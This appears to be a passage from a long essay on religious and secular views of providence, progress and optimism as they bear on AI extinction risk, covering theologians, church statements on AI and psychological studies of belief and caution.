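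The third is about the value of human beings. Aquinas held that people are the only bodily creatures who can know God, and that this makes them God's image. On this view, a universe where only one contented lizard remained would still contain some pleasure, but it would have lost the most valuable part of physical creation.

Riedener then considers the objection that God will take care of the risk of extinction. He compares extinction with road accidents. Christians who believe that every accident accords with God's will still stop at red lights and check their brakes, and they should be as careful about this as everyone else. Their faith may give them an ultimate serenity about whatever happens on the roads, but it gives them no reason to expect fewer accidents.

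Riedener rejects the suggestion, which he finds in the work of his fellow editor Dominic Roser, that Christians may give up some control. He thinks this position is unstable because God's existence should either require full caution or make caution unnecessary. The calculation about scripture gives a reason to doubt his argument. Someone who is 90% confident of a promise can consistently believe that the danger is smaller than an atheist thinks but still large enough to deserve great effort. Riedener's argument is stronger where nobody has a promise to rely on, as with brakes.

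Developers cannot excuse themselves by saying they never intended harm. Aquinas held that a person who kills by accident, without having taken due care, is in a sense guilty of homicide. In Riedener's example, a lecturer may not speed through a crossing just to be on time for a faculty meeting. Riedener concludes that reducing the risk of extinction is a strict duty, like the duty not to kill, and that people cannot make up for neglecting it by giving more to the poor. Strict duties also limit how people may reduce the risk, so a Thomist may not kill an innocent scientist to make the world safer, even if a utilitarian would approve.

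Two parts of the argument are harder to apply to AI. Riedener assumes that precautions would sacrifice little of a technology's benefit, whereas Andreessen and others think that slowing AI would lead to many deaths. AI might also replace humanity, leaving intelligence on earth but no people. Riedener leaves open whether the universe would then have lost its most valuable part or gained a more perfect form of reason. On Aquinas's principles, the answer should depend on whether a machine could know God.

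### Why trust need not mean passivity

A believer who accepted a promise of survival might think there was nothing left to do. Ancient philosophers called a similar inference the lazy argument. It holds that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to call the doctor as well as to recover.

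The Acts of the Apostles has an example of a promise that depends on what people do. During a violent storm at sea, Paul tells everyone aboard his ship that an angel has promised none of them will die. When the sailors try to slip away in the ship's boat, he warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. The soldiers cut the boat loose, and everyone gets ashore alive. Paul evidently believed that God would keep the promise partly through the sailors' skill.

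Calvin reasoned in the same way, even though he thought God had decreed the day of every person's death. He wrote that God has also entrusted people with the care of their own lives and given them warnings and remedies, which they have a duty to use. So a Calvinist engineer who knows how to make an AI system safer should do it, because her work may be the means God has decreed for people's survival.

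Believers also have a rule against creating a danger and then counting on God to remove it. In Matthew 4, the devil takes Jesus to the top of the Temple and tells him to jump, quoting a psalm in which God's angels catch the faithful. Jesus does not dispute the psalm, but answers with a verse from Deuteronomy that forbids people to put God to the test. An AI company that released a system it could not control, trusting God to contain it, would be testing God in the same way. People who pray for safety in dangerous times they did not choose are not doing this.

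Jewish and Muslim teachers made similar distinctions. In the Talmud, Rabbi Yannai says that people should never stand in a dangerous place and expect a miracle, because it may not happen, and if it does, it will be deducted from their merits. In a well-known hadith, or report about Muhammad, a man asks him whether to tie up his camel and trust in God or leave it loose and trust in God. Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God. The ninth-century scholar al-Tirmidhi included the story in his collection and recorded an earlier expert's doubts about its authenticity, but Muslims have quoted it ever since. In another hadith, someone holding a palm seedling when the last hour arrives is told to plant it if he can, though he will never eat its dates.

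The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave a more general reason for avoiding both passivity and overconfidence. He described human beings as both creatures and creators of history. As creators they are responsible for what they make, but as creatures they never see the whole of history or fully control it, and Niebuhr thought they did great harm when they forgot these limits. By this account, AI developers are responsible for what they build even if they trust God with the outcome, and they are mistaken if they expect to manage the whole future of intelligence.

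Some Catholics apply this idea to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* makes a Catholic case for "eschatological cooperation", in which people work with God towards his ultimate purpose for humanity, partly by protecting future generations.

Gordon Kaufman, a theologian at Harvard, argued in the 1980s that belief in an all-controlling God had become dangerous, because some believers would assume that God would prevent a nuclear war and others that God had willed one. He wanted theologians to rethink the idea of God. Chrysippus's reply shows that a believer can avoid the mistake without rethinking the idea of God, but Kaufman could still be right that many believers make it.

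### Trusting God without a theodicy

Believers who act responsibly may still want to know why God would permit a catastrophe. Some of the most devout have refused to offer a reason. In the Book of Job, a good man loses his children, his wealth and his health. His friends insist that because God is just, Job must have sinned. Job denies it and demands an explanation from God, but he never gets one. God speaks to him about the sea, the wild ox and the stars, but never mentions the wager with the Satan that began Job's troubles. God then tells the friends that, unlike Job, they have not spoken rightly.

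Kant used the story of Job in his 1791 essay on the failure of theodicies. He examined three complaints against God, about wickedness, pain and unpunished crime, and found all three possible answers to each inadequate. He thought the complaints remained unproven, because human reason cannot work out how the world of experience is related to God's wisdom. He admired Job for honestly saying what he thought, while Job's friends spoke as if God were listening and they hoped to win his favour. Almost any church court of Kant's own day, he wrote, would probably have condemned Job. He also observed that Job's faith rested on his morality, rather than the reverse, so it could survive without an explanation of his suffering.

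David Bentley Hart, an Eastern Orthodox theologian, wrote *The Doors of the Sea* (2005) after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people. He was angry with Christians who told the bereaved that the deaths served God's plan. Hart thinks Ivan Karamazov was right to reject any harmony that depends on the torture of children. He believes that suffering and death have no meaning or purpose of their own, and that God permits them but did not need them and will defeat them. It comforts him to believe that when he sees a child die, he is seeing the face of God's enemy rather than God's.

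Hart scorns theodicies more deeply than Plantinga does. Plantinga still thinks God has reasons for permitting evil, while Hart objects to the idea that God needed the evil at all.

Hart's view would change how a Christian talked about harm from AI. If a system killed a thousand people, a follower of Hegel might look for the freedom or knowledge that their deaths would eventually produce. Hart would call the deaths evil without looking for a benefit to justify them. He assures his readers of a good final outcome, which is one part of the four-part test for theodicies, but he rejects the part that makes harms necessary for that outcome. He therefore has no reason to treat an AI disaster as a stage that humanity had to go through.

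Hart and Lewis both blame fallen angels for the state of nature. Lewis suggested in *The Problem of Pain* (1940) that some powerful created being had been doing harm in the universe long before humans appeared, and that it might have corrupted the animals so that they came to live by eating one another. Hart believes that rebellious spiritual powers still hold the whole created order in bondage. People who believe that such powers have damaged the natural world have no reason to trust a process just because it is natural.

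### Deep theism

Theists can agree with almost everything that Carlsmith's deep atheist says about nature, a position some call deep theism. Most fish and insects produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which soon die, often by starving or being eaten alive. Deep theists consider evolution a horrifying process that nobody should revere, and they understand why someone who has thought about evolution would worry about AI. A powerful system optimizing for the wrong thing may destroy people without hating them, much as natural selection produces fish for sharks to eat without hating fish.

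Deep theists disagree with deep atheists about what lies behind nature. Deep atheists think that love and joy are brief exceptions in an indifferent universe, while deep theists think that the indifference is the exception. They believe that God has left the present world in some way apart from him, and that the life to come will be so good and last so long that it outweighs everything that happened here.

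A deep theist would apply the earlier example's 0.99 chance of a good outcome only to the end of history. Suppose a deep theist and a deep atheist both think there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone. They can read the same research, agree on how it would happen and support the same precautions, while disagreeing only about whether the dead will live again.

Even that disagreement can be smaller than it looks, because many theists believe that some people will suffer in hell forever. They trust God to be just, but they cannot say that everything will turn out well for everyone. The deep theism described here requires the belief that God will eventually save all people, which Hart also defends.

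Unlike Hart, deep theists usually offer a theodicy. They argue that people can show the greatest kinds of love only if they are vulnerable, as when a woman nurses her dying husband. Like soul-making, this argument may account for some human illness, but not for the death of a fish that is eaten on the day it hatches.

### Religious statements on AI

Religious organizations mostly tell people how to behave towards AI and seldom predict how it will turn out. An exception is *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published in April 2019. The signatories expect AI to far surpass many human abilities. They say they do not fear the future, because God knows everything and nothing people create can thwart his plan of redemption or take humanity's place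 as the bearer of God's image.

This is close to a promise that AI will not replace us, but it does not rule out extinction. Christians already believe that God's plan for a person survives that person's death, and it could survive the deaths of all people in the same way. The signatories also insist that people can never hand over their moral responsibility to a machine, so their confidence in God does not excuse developers.

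Jewish and Muslim leaders have joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020. In January 2023, Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz signed it on behalf of a commission of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah signed it for the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. It commits signatories to six principles, including transparency, reliability and the responsibility of those who design and use AI. A believer in any of the four doctrines of providence could accept these principles, since they describe people's duties to one another, whatever God intends to do.

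The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, begins from the belief that intelligence is a gift from God and part of being made in God's image. It connects this gift with the biblical calling to "till" and "keep" the earth. Aleteia's *Vatican offices release note on AI* (2025) quotes a passage that encourages science and technology as part of people's collaboration with God "in perfecting the visible creation", provided that they use their abilities responsibly. This is close to Aquinas's view that God works through creatures. The note also takes seriously some AI researchers' fear that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

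Pope Leo XIV has made AI a priority. The Associated Press article *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that his 2026 encyclical, "Magnificent Humanity", called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit. On 30 October 2026 he spoke about AI again in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, co-sponsored the meeting.

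According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, the Pope's first main point was that the future of AI "is not pre-determined". A follower of Aquinas can say this and still believe in providence, because God's plan includes the choices people freely make. A Calvinist would have to interpret it more narrowly, perhaps as denying that technology itself determines the outcome.

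Leo's second point was that machines are "tools, not persons". He warned against giving them legal personhood because he was concerned that it would obscure human responsibility, but the distinction also bears on the question Riedener left open. If AI systems are only tools, they cannot take over humanity's role as the image of God, however intelligent they become. On Riedener's third argument, a future in which they replaced us would then be as great a loss as one with no intelligence on earth.

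The other points were that people must never delegate certain decisions, that AI must serve the common good, and that effective international institutions are needed to put familiar ethical principles into practice. The pope called this last need the "most urgent", as the Associated Press reports, and asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for any harm that AI causes. Since he asked for remedies, he is evidently not counting on God to prevent every harm.

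## Whether trust in God or progress makes people less careful

Calvin and Aquinas gave believers good reasons to take precautions, but believers do not always act on those reasons. Kaufman feared that some Christians would do nothing about nuclear war because they expected God to prevent it, and people who trust in progress might neglect the risks of AI in the same way. Psychologists can test the two claims behind this fear: that belief in progress does for secular people what belief in God does for religious ones, and that either belief makes people less careful.

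### Losing control and turning to God

The first claim draws on compensatory control theory, which holds that people dislike seeing the world as random. When they feel they have little control over their own lives, they put more faith in something else that seems to be in control, such as a government or God. *God and the Government* (Kay and colleagues, 2008) reported three experiments that supported the theory. In the best known, people recalled a recent pleasant event that they had either controlled completely or not controlled at all. They then rated how plausible it was that God, or some other nonhuman being, controls what happens in the universe. Those who had recalled an event outside their control rated this as more plausible. The difference disappeared when the questions described God as a creator rather than a controller.

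The experiment had only about nine people in each group. With so few people, a simple comparison reaches statistical significance only if the averages differ by roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Reviews of related experiments estimated smaller effects, of 0.38 and 0.54 standard deviations. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) calculated that a study of this size would have had only a 12% to 17% chance of detecting effects of that size.

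They then repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, with Kay as a co-author and the analysis registered in advance. On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Americans who recalled an uncontrollable event averaged 3.37 and those who recalled a controllable one averaged 3.20, a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations. In the Netherlands, contrary to the prediction, the averages were 2.55 and 2.76. The American results were about 11 times as probable if the task had no effect as if it had the predicted effect, and the Dutch results about five times as probable. Of seven earlier studies that included some version of the comparison, most gave weak evidence, one strongly supported the effect and one counted against it.

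Defenders of the theory can point out that the task did not make people feel less in control of their lives in general, so it may never have produced the anxiety that is supposed to strengthen belief. One participant, for example, recalled a neighbour quietly paying for dinner, which is unlikely to feel threatening. This argument may defend the theory, but it doesn't support the 2008 experiment, which used the same task.

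Hoogeveen and colleagues also found that Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God. The correlation was −0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1, and they found no such link in the Netherlands. The belief might also cause the feeling, since people who think God directs everything have a reason to feel less in control of their own lives.

### Progress as a substitute for God

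*Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four small studies that applied the theory to belief in progress. Rutjens and two co-authors first published them in 2010. In the first, students recalled an event they had controlled or one they had not, read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion, and rated its author. In the second, students gave three reasons why the future can or cannot be controlled, and half of them read an attack on the Dutch railways instead of the essay on progress. The third compared students on an aeroplane with students on a campus. In the fourth, some students drew lines to show how they expected technology and morality to develop by 2100.

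The last column of the table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

| Measure | People | Less control | More control | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the anti-progress author, first study (1 to 9) | 36 | 4.42 | 5.63 | 0.97 |
| Rating of the anti-progress author, second study (1 to 9) | about 78 | 4.06 | 5.01 | 0.86 |
| Belief in progress, aeroplane and campus (1 to 7) | 43 | 4.13 | 3.41 | 0.70 |
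| Moral progress expected by 2100 (rise of the line in mm) | 43 | 6.77 | 1.10 | 0.73 |

All four differences went in the direction Rutjens predicted. Loss of control made almost no difference to ratings of the railway critic, so it did not simply make students harsher. The result for moral progress is the most interesting. Rutjens follows the philosopher John Gray, who thinks anyone can observe scientific progress but moral progress is a matter of faith. Students who had been thinking about being in control expected hardly any moral progress.

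But Kay's original experiment also produced large effects from small samples. Another problem with the aeroplane study is that nobody assigned the students to fly. Passengers may have been looking forward to a holiday, and they were sitting inside a successful piece of technology. Rutjens argues that feelings of control explain the difference, but a study of 43 people is too small to settle that.

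In Rutjens's favour, asking students for unpleasant memories in the fourth study lowered their general sense of control from 5.26 to 4.39 on a seven-point scale. But Hoogeveen and colleagues cite seven experiments from 2018 that found no evidence that several tasks of this kind work. Rutjens also notes that the passengers believed more in progress but not more in God, and takes this as support for the idea that progress is a secular equivalent of religion. However, all 43 students had said they were not religious, so they were unlikely to turn to God in either place.

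Studies of the link between belief in progress and contentment have used much larger samples. *Belief in scientific-technological progress and life satisfaction* (Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Fetchenhauer, 2016) found that belief in progress predicted life satisfaction better than religious belief did in a representative Dutch sample. The University of Cologne's *Did you know that believing in scientific progress makes people more satisfied* (2016) reports that when the same researchers looked at 72 countries, people who believed in progress were more satisfied in 69 of them. Religious people were more satisfied in 23 and less satisfied in ten.

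These are correlations, and contented people may view technology more favorably. The questions also measured a modest belief. Quartz's *To be happier, pray at the altar of progress* quotes one statement the Dutch participants rated: "science and technology are making our lives healthier, easier, and more comfortable". Someone can agree because of vaccines and washing machines without thinking that history has a guaranteed direction. This belief is closer to what Blumenberg considered a reasonable belief in progress than to a replacement for providence.

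The magazine Reason adds that the two beliefs were largely independent of each other. If belief in progress had replaced belief in God, we might expect people to hold one or the other. Believers in progress felt more in control of their own lives, while religious people felt less in control, so the two beliefs do not seem to serve quite the same purpose.

In Rutjens's aeroplane study, by contrast, people who felt *less* in control believed more in progress. Both results could be right if losing control leads people to believe in progress, and that belief restores their sense of control. But then the theory fits a correlation in either direction, so only experiments or studies that follow people over time could test it.

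### Reminders of God and risky choices

If believers expect God to protect them, reminding them of God might make them bolder. Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, reported this result in seven studies of risks with no moral element. Reminders made risky options seem less dangerous, and the effect was stronger among people who saw God as a reliable source of safety. A separate team led by Chan had similar results in a laboratory balloon game. PsyPost (2014) reported that the reminders affected even atheists, which is hard to explain by expected protection, since atheists presumably expect none from God.

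Other researchers did not replicate the finding. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* (Gervais and colleagues, 2020) repeated two of the original studies with 1,104 people and a plan registered in advance, and did not find the effect by any of four statistical standards. The old and new data combined were about 11 times as probable if reminders had no effect as under a standard alternative hypothesis. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, also records a failed replication by Boyce and colleagues in 2023.

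The psychologist Cindel White suspected that the problem was priming, the method used in both the original studies and the failed replications. Priming means exposing people to an idea and seeing whether it affects what they do next. In an abstract quoted in Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*, White and her colleagues call the religious primes outdated and now known to be ineffective. Their own study found that participants were more likely to take risks when they thought about God as a benevolent protector (Medical Xpress, 2023).

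This is the best reason not to reject the hypothesis, but it supports only the narrower claim that people may feel safer while thinking specifically about God's protection, just as they may while thinking about their insurance. It doesn't follow that they take more risks in ordinary life. If White is right about the primes, the original studies and the failed replications are equally weak evidence about the hypothesis.

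### Thinking about God and accepting advice from AI

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. Participants who were thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI system's recommendations on matters from food and films to mutual funds and dental procedures. Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that people make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. This explanation does not involve protection. They also reported supporting data on the use of robo-advisers, programs that manage investments, by 53,563 people in 21 countries.

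Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments and closely followed the original procedures. None of the effects differed statistically from zero. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. Moore and colleagues did not attempt the other three experiments and could not explain why the effects did not appear.

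Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, proposed that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. That is possible, but excluding people who ignore the instructions can bias an experiment. If a task about God and a task about something else lead different kinds of people to ignore the instructions, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

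Even if the original effect is real, accepting advice from an AI system is not necessarily careless. Someone who distrusts a salesman's choice of mutual fund may be wise to consult a program. Trusting a program to choose a fund is also very different from trusting companies to build a superintelligence.

### Are religious people less worried about AI?

Surveys, which measure beliefs people already hold, show that most Americans are uneasy about AI. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how they felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

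Many of these worried people must believe in God. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite a 2016 Gallup figure of 79% for belief in God among Americans. If that still held, and 73% are concerned, at least 73 + 79 − 100 = 52% of Americans would both believe in God and be concerned. That is about two-thirds of believers, even if every unbeliever is worried. If belief has since fallen to 70%, the minimum is still 61% of believers. So belief in God does not generally stop people from worrying about extinction, though these figures don't show whether believers worry more or less than others.

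Some evidence suggests that religious people worry more about AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys in which people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to it. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second asked 411 religious Americans how far they saw AI as a threat, and examined whether moral outlook, belief that God created people in his image and dislike of "playing God" could explain the link. The results suggest that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature help explain it. Someone who objects to AI for these reasons may not fear that it will escape human control, and might object just as much to a perfectly safe system.

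Other surveys suggest the opposite. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* found that more religious students in Poland and the United Kingdom expressed more trust in AI. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) asked two US samples of about 350 people each how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from never to once a day or more. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often. The correlation was 0.31 in the first sample and 0.33 in the second, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought advice. The link remained after Zheng and colleagues controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

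Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they ask everybody more often. Zheng and colleagues measured how often participants consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI. When they accounted for this, for participants' open-mindedness on moral questions and for how much authority participants gave chatbots, religious practice had no significant direct link with asking chatbots in the first sample and only a small one in the second. With demographic controls, more religious participants in the second sample did not give chatbots significantly more authority than less religious participants did.

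People can also trust AI and worry about it at the same time. Christianity Daily reported a November 2025 survey by the Barna Group, a Christian research organization, in which 48% of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*, a September 2026 article in the same publication, reported Barna research in which 83% of practising Christians were concerned that AI could misinterpret Scripture, compared with 74% of all US adults. Christians can therefore look trusting or wary depending on which question a pollster asks.

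AI may also affect religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes a preregistered experiment with 1,400 people in which reading about advances in AI reduced religious conviction more than reading about other scientific advances did. If this also happens outside the laboratory, people who use AI a lot may become less religious. Religious people would then look more wary of AI even if their faith was not the cause.

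### Brief prompts and settled beliefs

A lifelong belief may affect how careful people are even if a prompt reminding them of it does not. Showing a vegetarian a picture of a cow probably won't change what she orders for lunch, but her beliefs about animals still determine it. Someone who has trusted in providence for forty years may already have adjusted her sense of danger, in which case a few words about God would add nothing. Researchers can establish what a prompt causes because they can assign prompts at random, but they can't assign lifelong faith that way.

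Surveys can measure settled belief, but they cannot easily separate its effects from those of everything that comes with it, such as religious rules. Kupor and colleagues and PsyPost both note that religious people tend to take fewer risks. PsyPost's examples are gambling and unprotected casual sex, which many religions condemn, so religious people may avoid them in order to obey a rule. No traditional rule covers how many safety tests an AI company should run, so the same pattern may not hold there.

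Researchers could test more directly whether trust in God makes people less careful by asking them whether they think God would prevent human extinction. They could then compare support for precautions against AI among people who answer differently but are similar in age, politics and religious practice. Until someone does this, the evidence gives little reason to assume that believers will be either careless or careful about AI.

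The evidence about progress and caution is even thinner, because neither Rutjens nor Stavrova and colleagues measured caution. The closest either came was in Rutjens's fourth study, where students ranked three ways of cutting carbon emissions: hybrid and electric cars, road pricing, and limits on driving. Those who had been thinking about a loss of control ranked the cars slightly higher than the others did. This may show a preference for technical solutions over restraint, but most students in both groups put the cars first, and wanting cleaner cars isn't careless. The study also tested the effect of thinking about a loss of control, not of believing in progress.

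The kind of providence people believe in may also matter. Landau, Khenfer and colleagues (2018), in *When and Why Does Belief In a Controlling God Strengthen Goal Commitment?*, found that belief in God's control made people more committed to their goals when it implied a predictable world. It had no such effect when people thought God acted in mysterious ways, as sceptical theists do. This counts against the idea that trust in God simply makes people passive, but people who are more committed to their goals aren't necessarily more careful. An AI developer with more faith in an orderly world might work harder on safety or on releasing her product first.

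## Optimism and hope without a trustworthy universe

Someone who believes in neither providence nor guaranteed progress can still be glad to be alive and think the world is, on the whole, all right. In *The Problem of Evil for Atheists* (2024), the philosopher Yujin Nagasawa argues that this attitude is harder to defend than most atheists realize. He thinks suffering is a problem for nearly everyone, and may well be a worse one for atheists than for believers.

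### The problem of evil for atheists

In outline, Nagasawa's argument runs:

1. Many atheists, like most theists, are modest optimists. They expect the environment in which we exist to be, overall and fundamentally, not bad.
2. Natural selection makes pain inevitable for countless sentient animals. This is systemic evil.
3. Suffering so extensive, in the very process that produced us, suggests that our environment is bad, overall and fundamentally.
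4. Modest optimists therefore find the world worse than they expected, whether or not they believe in God.
5. Theists can appeal to goods beyond nature, such as God and a life after death, which might outweigh the suffering. Atheists who think that nature is all there is cannot.
6. If atheists find a good answer within nature, theists can adopt it too, because they also believe in nature.
7. The problem is therefore harder for atheists than for theists.

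Nagasawa does not offer this as a proof that God exists. He thinks it gives optimists an indirect motivation to prefer theism.

Nagasawa supports the first premise with empirical research and the views of individual atheists. In an earlier essay with the same title, he quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who said in 2010 that "we have cause to give thanks for our highly improbable existence". Dawkins had also called natural selection a very unpleasant process and said he did not want to live in that kind of world. Nagasawa compares the world to a painting in which good things are yellow and bad things are grey. Optimists see a mostly yellow picture, but under the surface is a huge grey area that represents the suffering on which our existence depends. Theists can reply that nature is only a small part of the picture.

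Atheists might answer that they can be glad to exist while regretting how they came to exist. The philosopher Janna Thompson took this view of historical injustices. If your grandparents met only because of the Holocaust, you can consistently wish they had met another way. Nagasawa thinks this answer fails for natural selection. To exist without it, we would need different laws of nature, and we might have to be silicon-based beings or immaterial spirits. He argues that anyone who wished for such a world could not really be happy with this one. But that doesn't follow, because people can be happy in their home town and still wish it had a different climate.

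### Giving up the optimism

In *Optimism without theism*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane replies to Nagasawa's claim in the earlier essay that systemic evil provides "a reason to give up atheism". Kahane objects that atheism is only the claim that a certain being does not exist, and implies nothing about how good everything else is. If an atheist discovers that her optimism conflicts with the facts about evolution, she should give up the optimism. Becoming a theist to keep it would be wishful thinking. Kahane compares this to a student who fails an exam and concludes that the teacher must be conspiring against her.

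In the book, Nagasawa accepts that the world may be that bad, but points out that theism offers optimists another option. In a review of the book, Maikki Aakko (2025) observes that the problem then affects atheists only if they are optimists. Aakko suggests that Nagasawa could strengthen his case by treating optimism as evidence. Perhaps so many people feel that the world is not bad because it isn't. However, natural selection would probably favour creatures who found life worth living, whatever the world was like.

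Nagasawa has since emphasized what atheists lose if they give up optimism. In *Reversing the Problem of Evil* (2025), he imagines Jane, whose child dies in pain from a genetic illness. Jane stops believing in God, but she still has to live with the cruelty and unfairness of the death. He also imagines James, who lives in the twenty-fifth century, when everyone believes an argument has definitively refuted theism. If someone found a flaw in that argument and a powerful new case for God, James would welcome the news, because the victims of suffering might receive justice.

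Kahane can agree with most of this. He says it may be perfectly appropriate to wish ardently that God existed. But James has reason to feel relieved only if the new case for God is sound, and his wanting relief is not evidence that it is sound. Nagasawa concedes that an atheist can consistently be a thorough pessimist, though he knows of few who are.

Kahane also doubts that evolution forces atheists into pessimism. He argues that natural selection matters here only as a cause of suffering. Cancer causes suffering too, but the world would be just as bad if something else had caused the same suffering. So we have to consider how much good and bad there is in total, and the painting is a poor guide to that. Evolution has lasted far longer than humanity, but its length alone does not make it count for more. If size and duration determined value, the universe would be neither good nor bad, since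 nearly all of it is empty.

The balance of good and bad in the world is very hard to estimate. Several writers argue that most wild animals have lives with more bad in them than good, but Darwin thought happiness prevailed. Human love, knowledge and art may or may not count for more than animal pleasure and pain. Humanity might survive for many millions of years, in a utopia or something much worse, and there may be other civilizations. Kahane concludes that atheists are in no position even to guess whether the world is good overall.

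If the world did turn out to be bad, Kahane thinks our lives would not have to change much. Helping someone would still make the world less awful. A person whose own life was going reasonably well could also be glad, given that so much has gone badly, that she exists and is doing well. Kahane thinks this conditional gladness can be deep, and that dark surroundings often make it stronger. He sees one difficult case, in which a lifeless universe was a realistic alternative to an awful one. It is then hard to justify preferring the awful one, all things considered, just because you are enjoying your life in it.

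### Smaller kinds of optimism

Atheists might instead keep an optimism too weak for systemic evil to threaten. In a 2024 review of Nagasawa's book, the philosopher Graham Oppy says he is inclined to think the world is "not too bad", though he has not decided whether it is bad. He is not disappointed, because he finds the world as he expected it to be.

In *Response to Graham Oppy’s Review of The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, Nagasawa first argues that the suffering of so many animals makes the world look too bad, and finds it ironic that a theist is trying to convince an atheist of this. He then argues that if Oppy is right, theists have no problem either, because they do not expect the world to be too bad. For the problem to affect only theists, Oppy would have to show that the world is bad enough to count against God but not bad enough to undermine his own view. Oppy admits that nobody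 can calculate where "too bad" begins.

The second answer is weak because theists usually expect a world that is much better than "not too bad". Suppose we could score worlds from −100 to 100, an all-powerful and perfectly good God would create nothing below 60, and Oppy considers a world too bad only if it scores below −20. Any score between −20 and 60 would then be a problem for theists but not for Oppy. That range is wide, so his position doesn't require the world's score to fall within narrow limits. Theists can reply that heaven raises the total above 60, but that reply depends on a heaven that atheists have no new reason to believe in.

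Oppy also points out that natural selection worked for billions of years before any creature could feel pain. He thinks pain began around 600 million years ago. Nagasawa accepts the correction and restates his claim to say that once there are sentient animals, natural selection inevitably makes them suffer.

In *Selfish Comparative Optimism* (2025), Wilson Sugeng suggests two other ways for atheists to lower their expectations. One is to be optimistic only about their own lives. Nagasawa thinks few people stop there, because a rational person who has a child presumably believes that the child is entering a good world. Sugeng replies that the parent may be selfish, or may be thinking only of the child's surroundings. A couple with a safe home and a good school nearby may have a child without considering how animals suffer from predators.

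Sugeng also suggests saying that existence is better than non-existence, without claiming that it is good. The philosopher David Benatar would deny even this. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it, so a person who never exists loses nothing. Sugeng answers, following Thaddeus Metz, that the absence of pain in an empty world is merely not bad. He adds that most people can judge for themselves that their existence is worth having.

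Sugeng shows that an atheist can be optimistic without inconsistency, but only by claiming very little about the world. A contented person could truthfully say "My life is better for me than no life" in almost any universe, even one where nearly everyone else is miserable.

He also argues that atheists can use some theodicies. Some theologians hold that natural selection was the only way to produce creatures with interests and behaviour of their own. An atheist can agree, and can value those creatures enough to think the process was worth the suffering. The argument may even suit atheists better, since they don't have to explain why an omnipotent God had no other way. However, they can't use theodicies that promise a mouse or a murdered child compensation after death.

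### Hope and probability

Jonbäck offers atheists hope, which requires less belief than optimism. Optimists, in his sense, have to think that the world is probably good overall, while people who hope only have to want it to be good and think that it might be. An atheist who accepts Bergmann's doubts about our knowledge of good and evil can't say that the world is probably good or that it is probably bad. She can therefore hope, but she can no longer rely on arguments such as Rowe's, which may have been among her reasons for being an atheist.

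People can hope for a good outcome without doubting that it is unlikely. A patient who knows she has a 10% chance of recovery can hope to recover while expecting to die. Someone's hope for a good outcome is therefore almost no evidence of how likely they think it is. Two engineers may both hope that AI will go well when one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 95%, but they should probably make quite different decisions about what to build.

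### Verdicts on the world and forecasts about AI

Modest optimism, as Nagasawa limits it, is an overall judgment about "the past, the present, and the foreseeable future in Earth's natural history". Most of the suffering that counts against it happened to animals that are already dead. A forecast about AI concerns only what one technology will do next.

Optimism about the world as a whole can easily diverge from optimism about AI. Suppose the value of everything that has happened on earth so far is −1,000, and that AI will add 200 if it goes well and subtract 200 if it goes badly. The total will be −800 or −1,200. A pessimist about the world is right in both cases, so she can't infer from this which will happen. If the value so far is +1,000 instead, an optimist about the world will be right even if AI causes a catastrophe.

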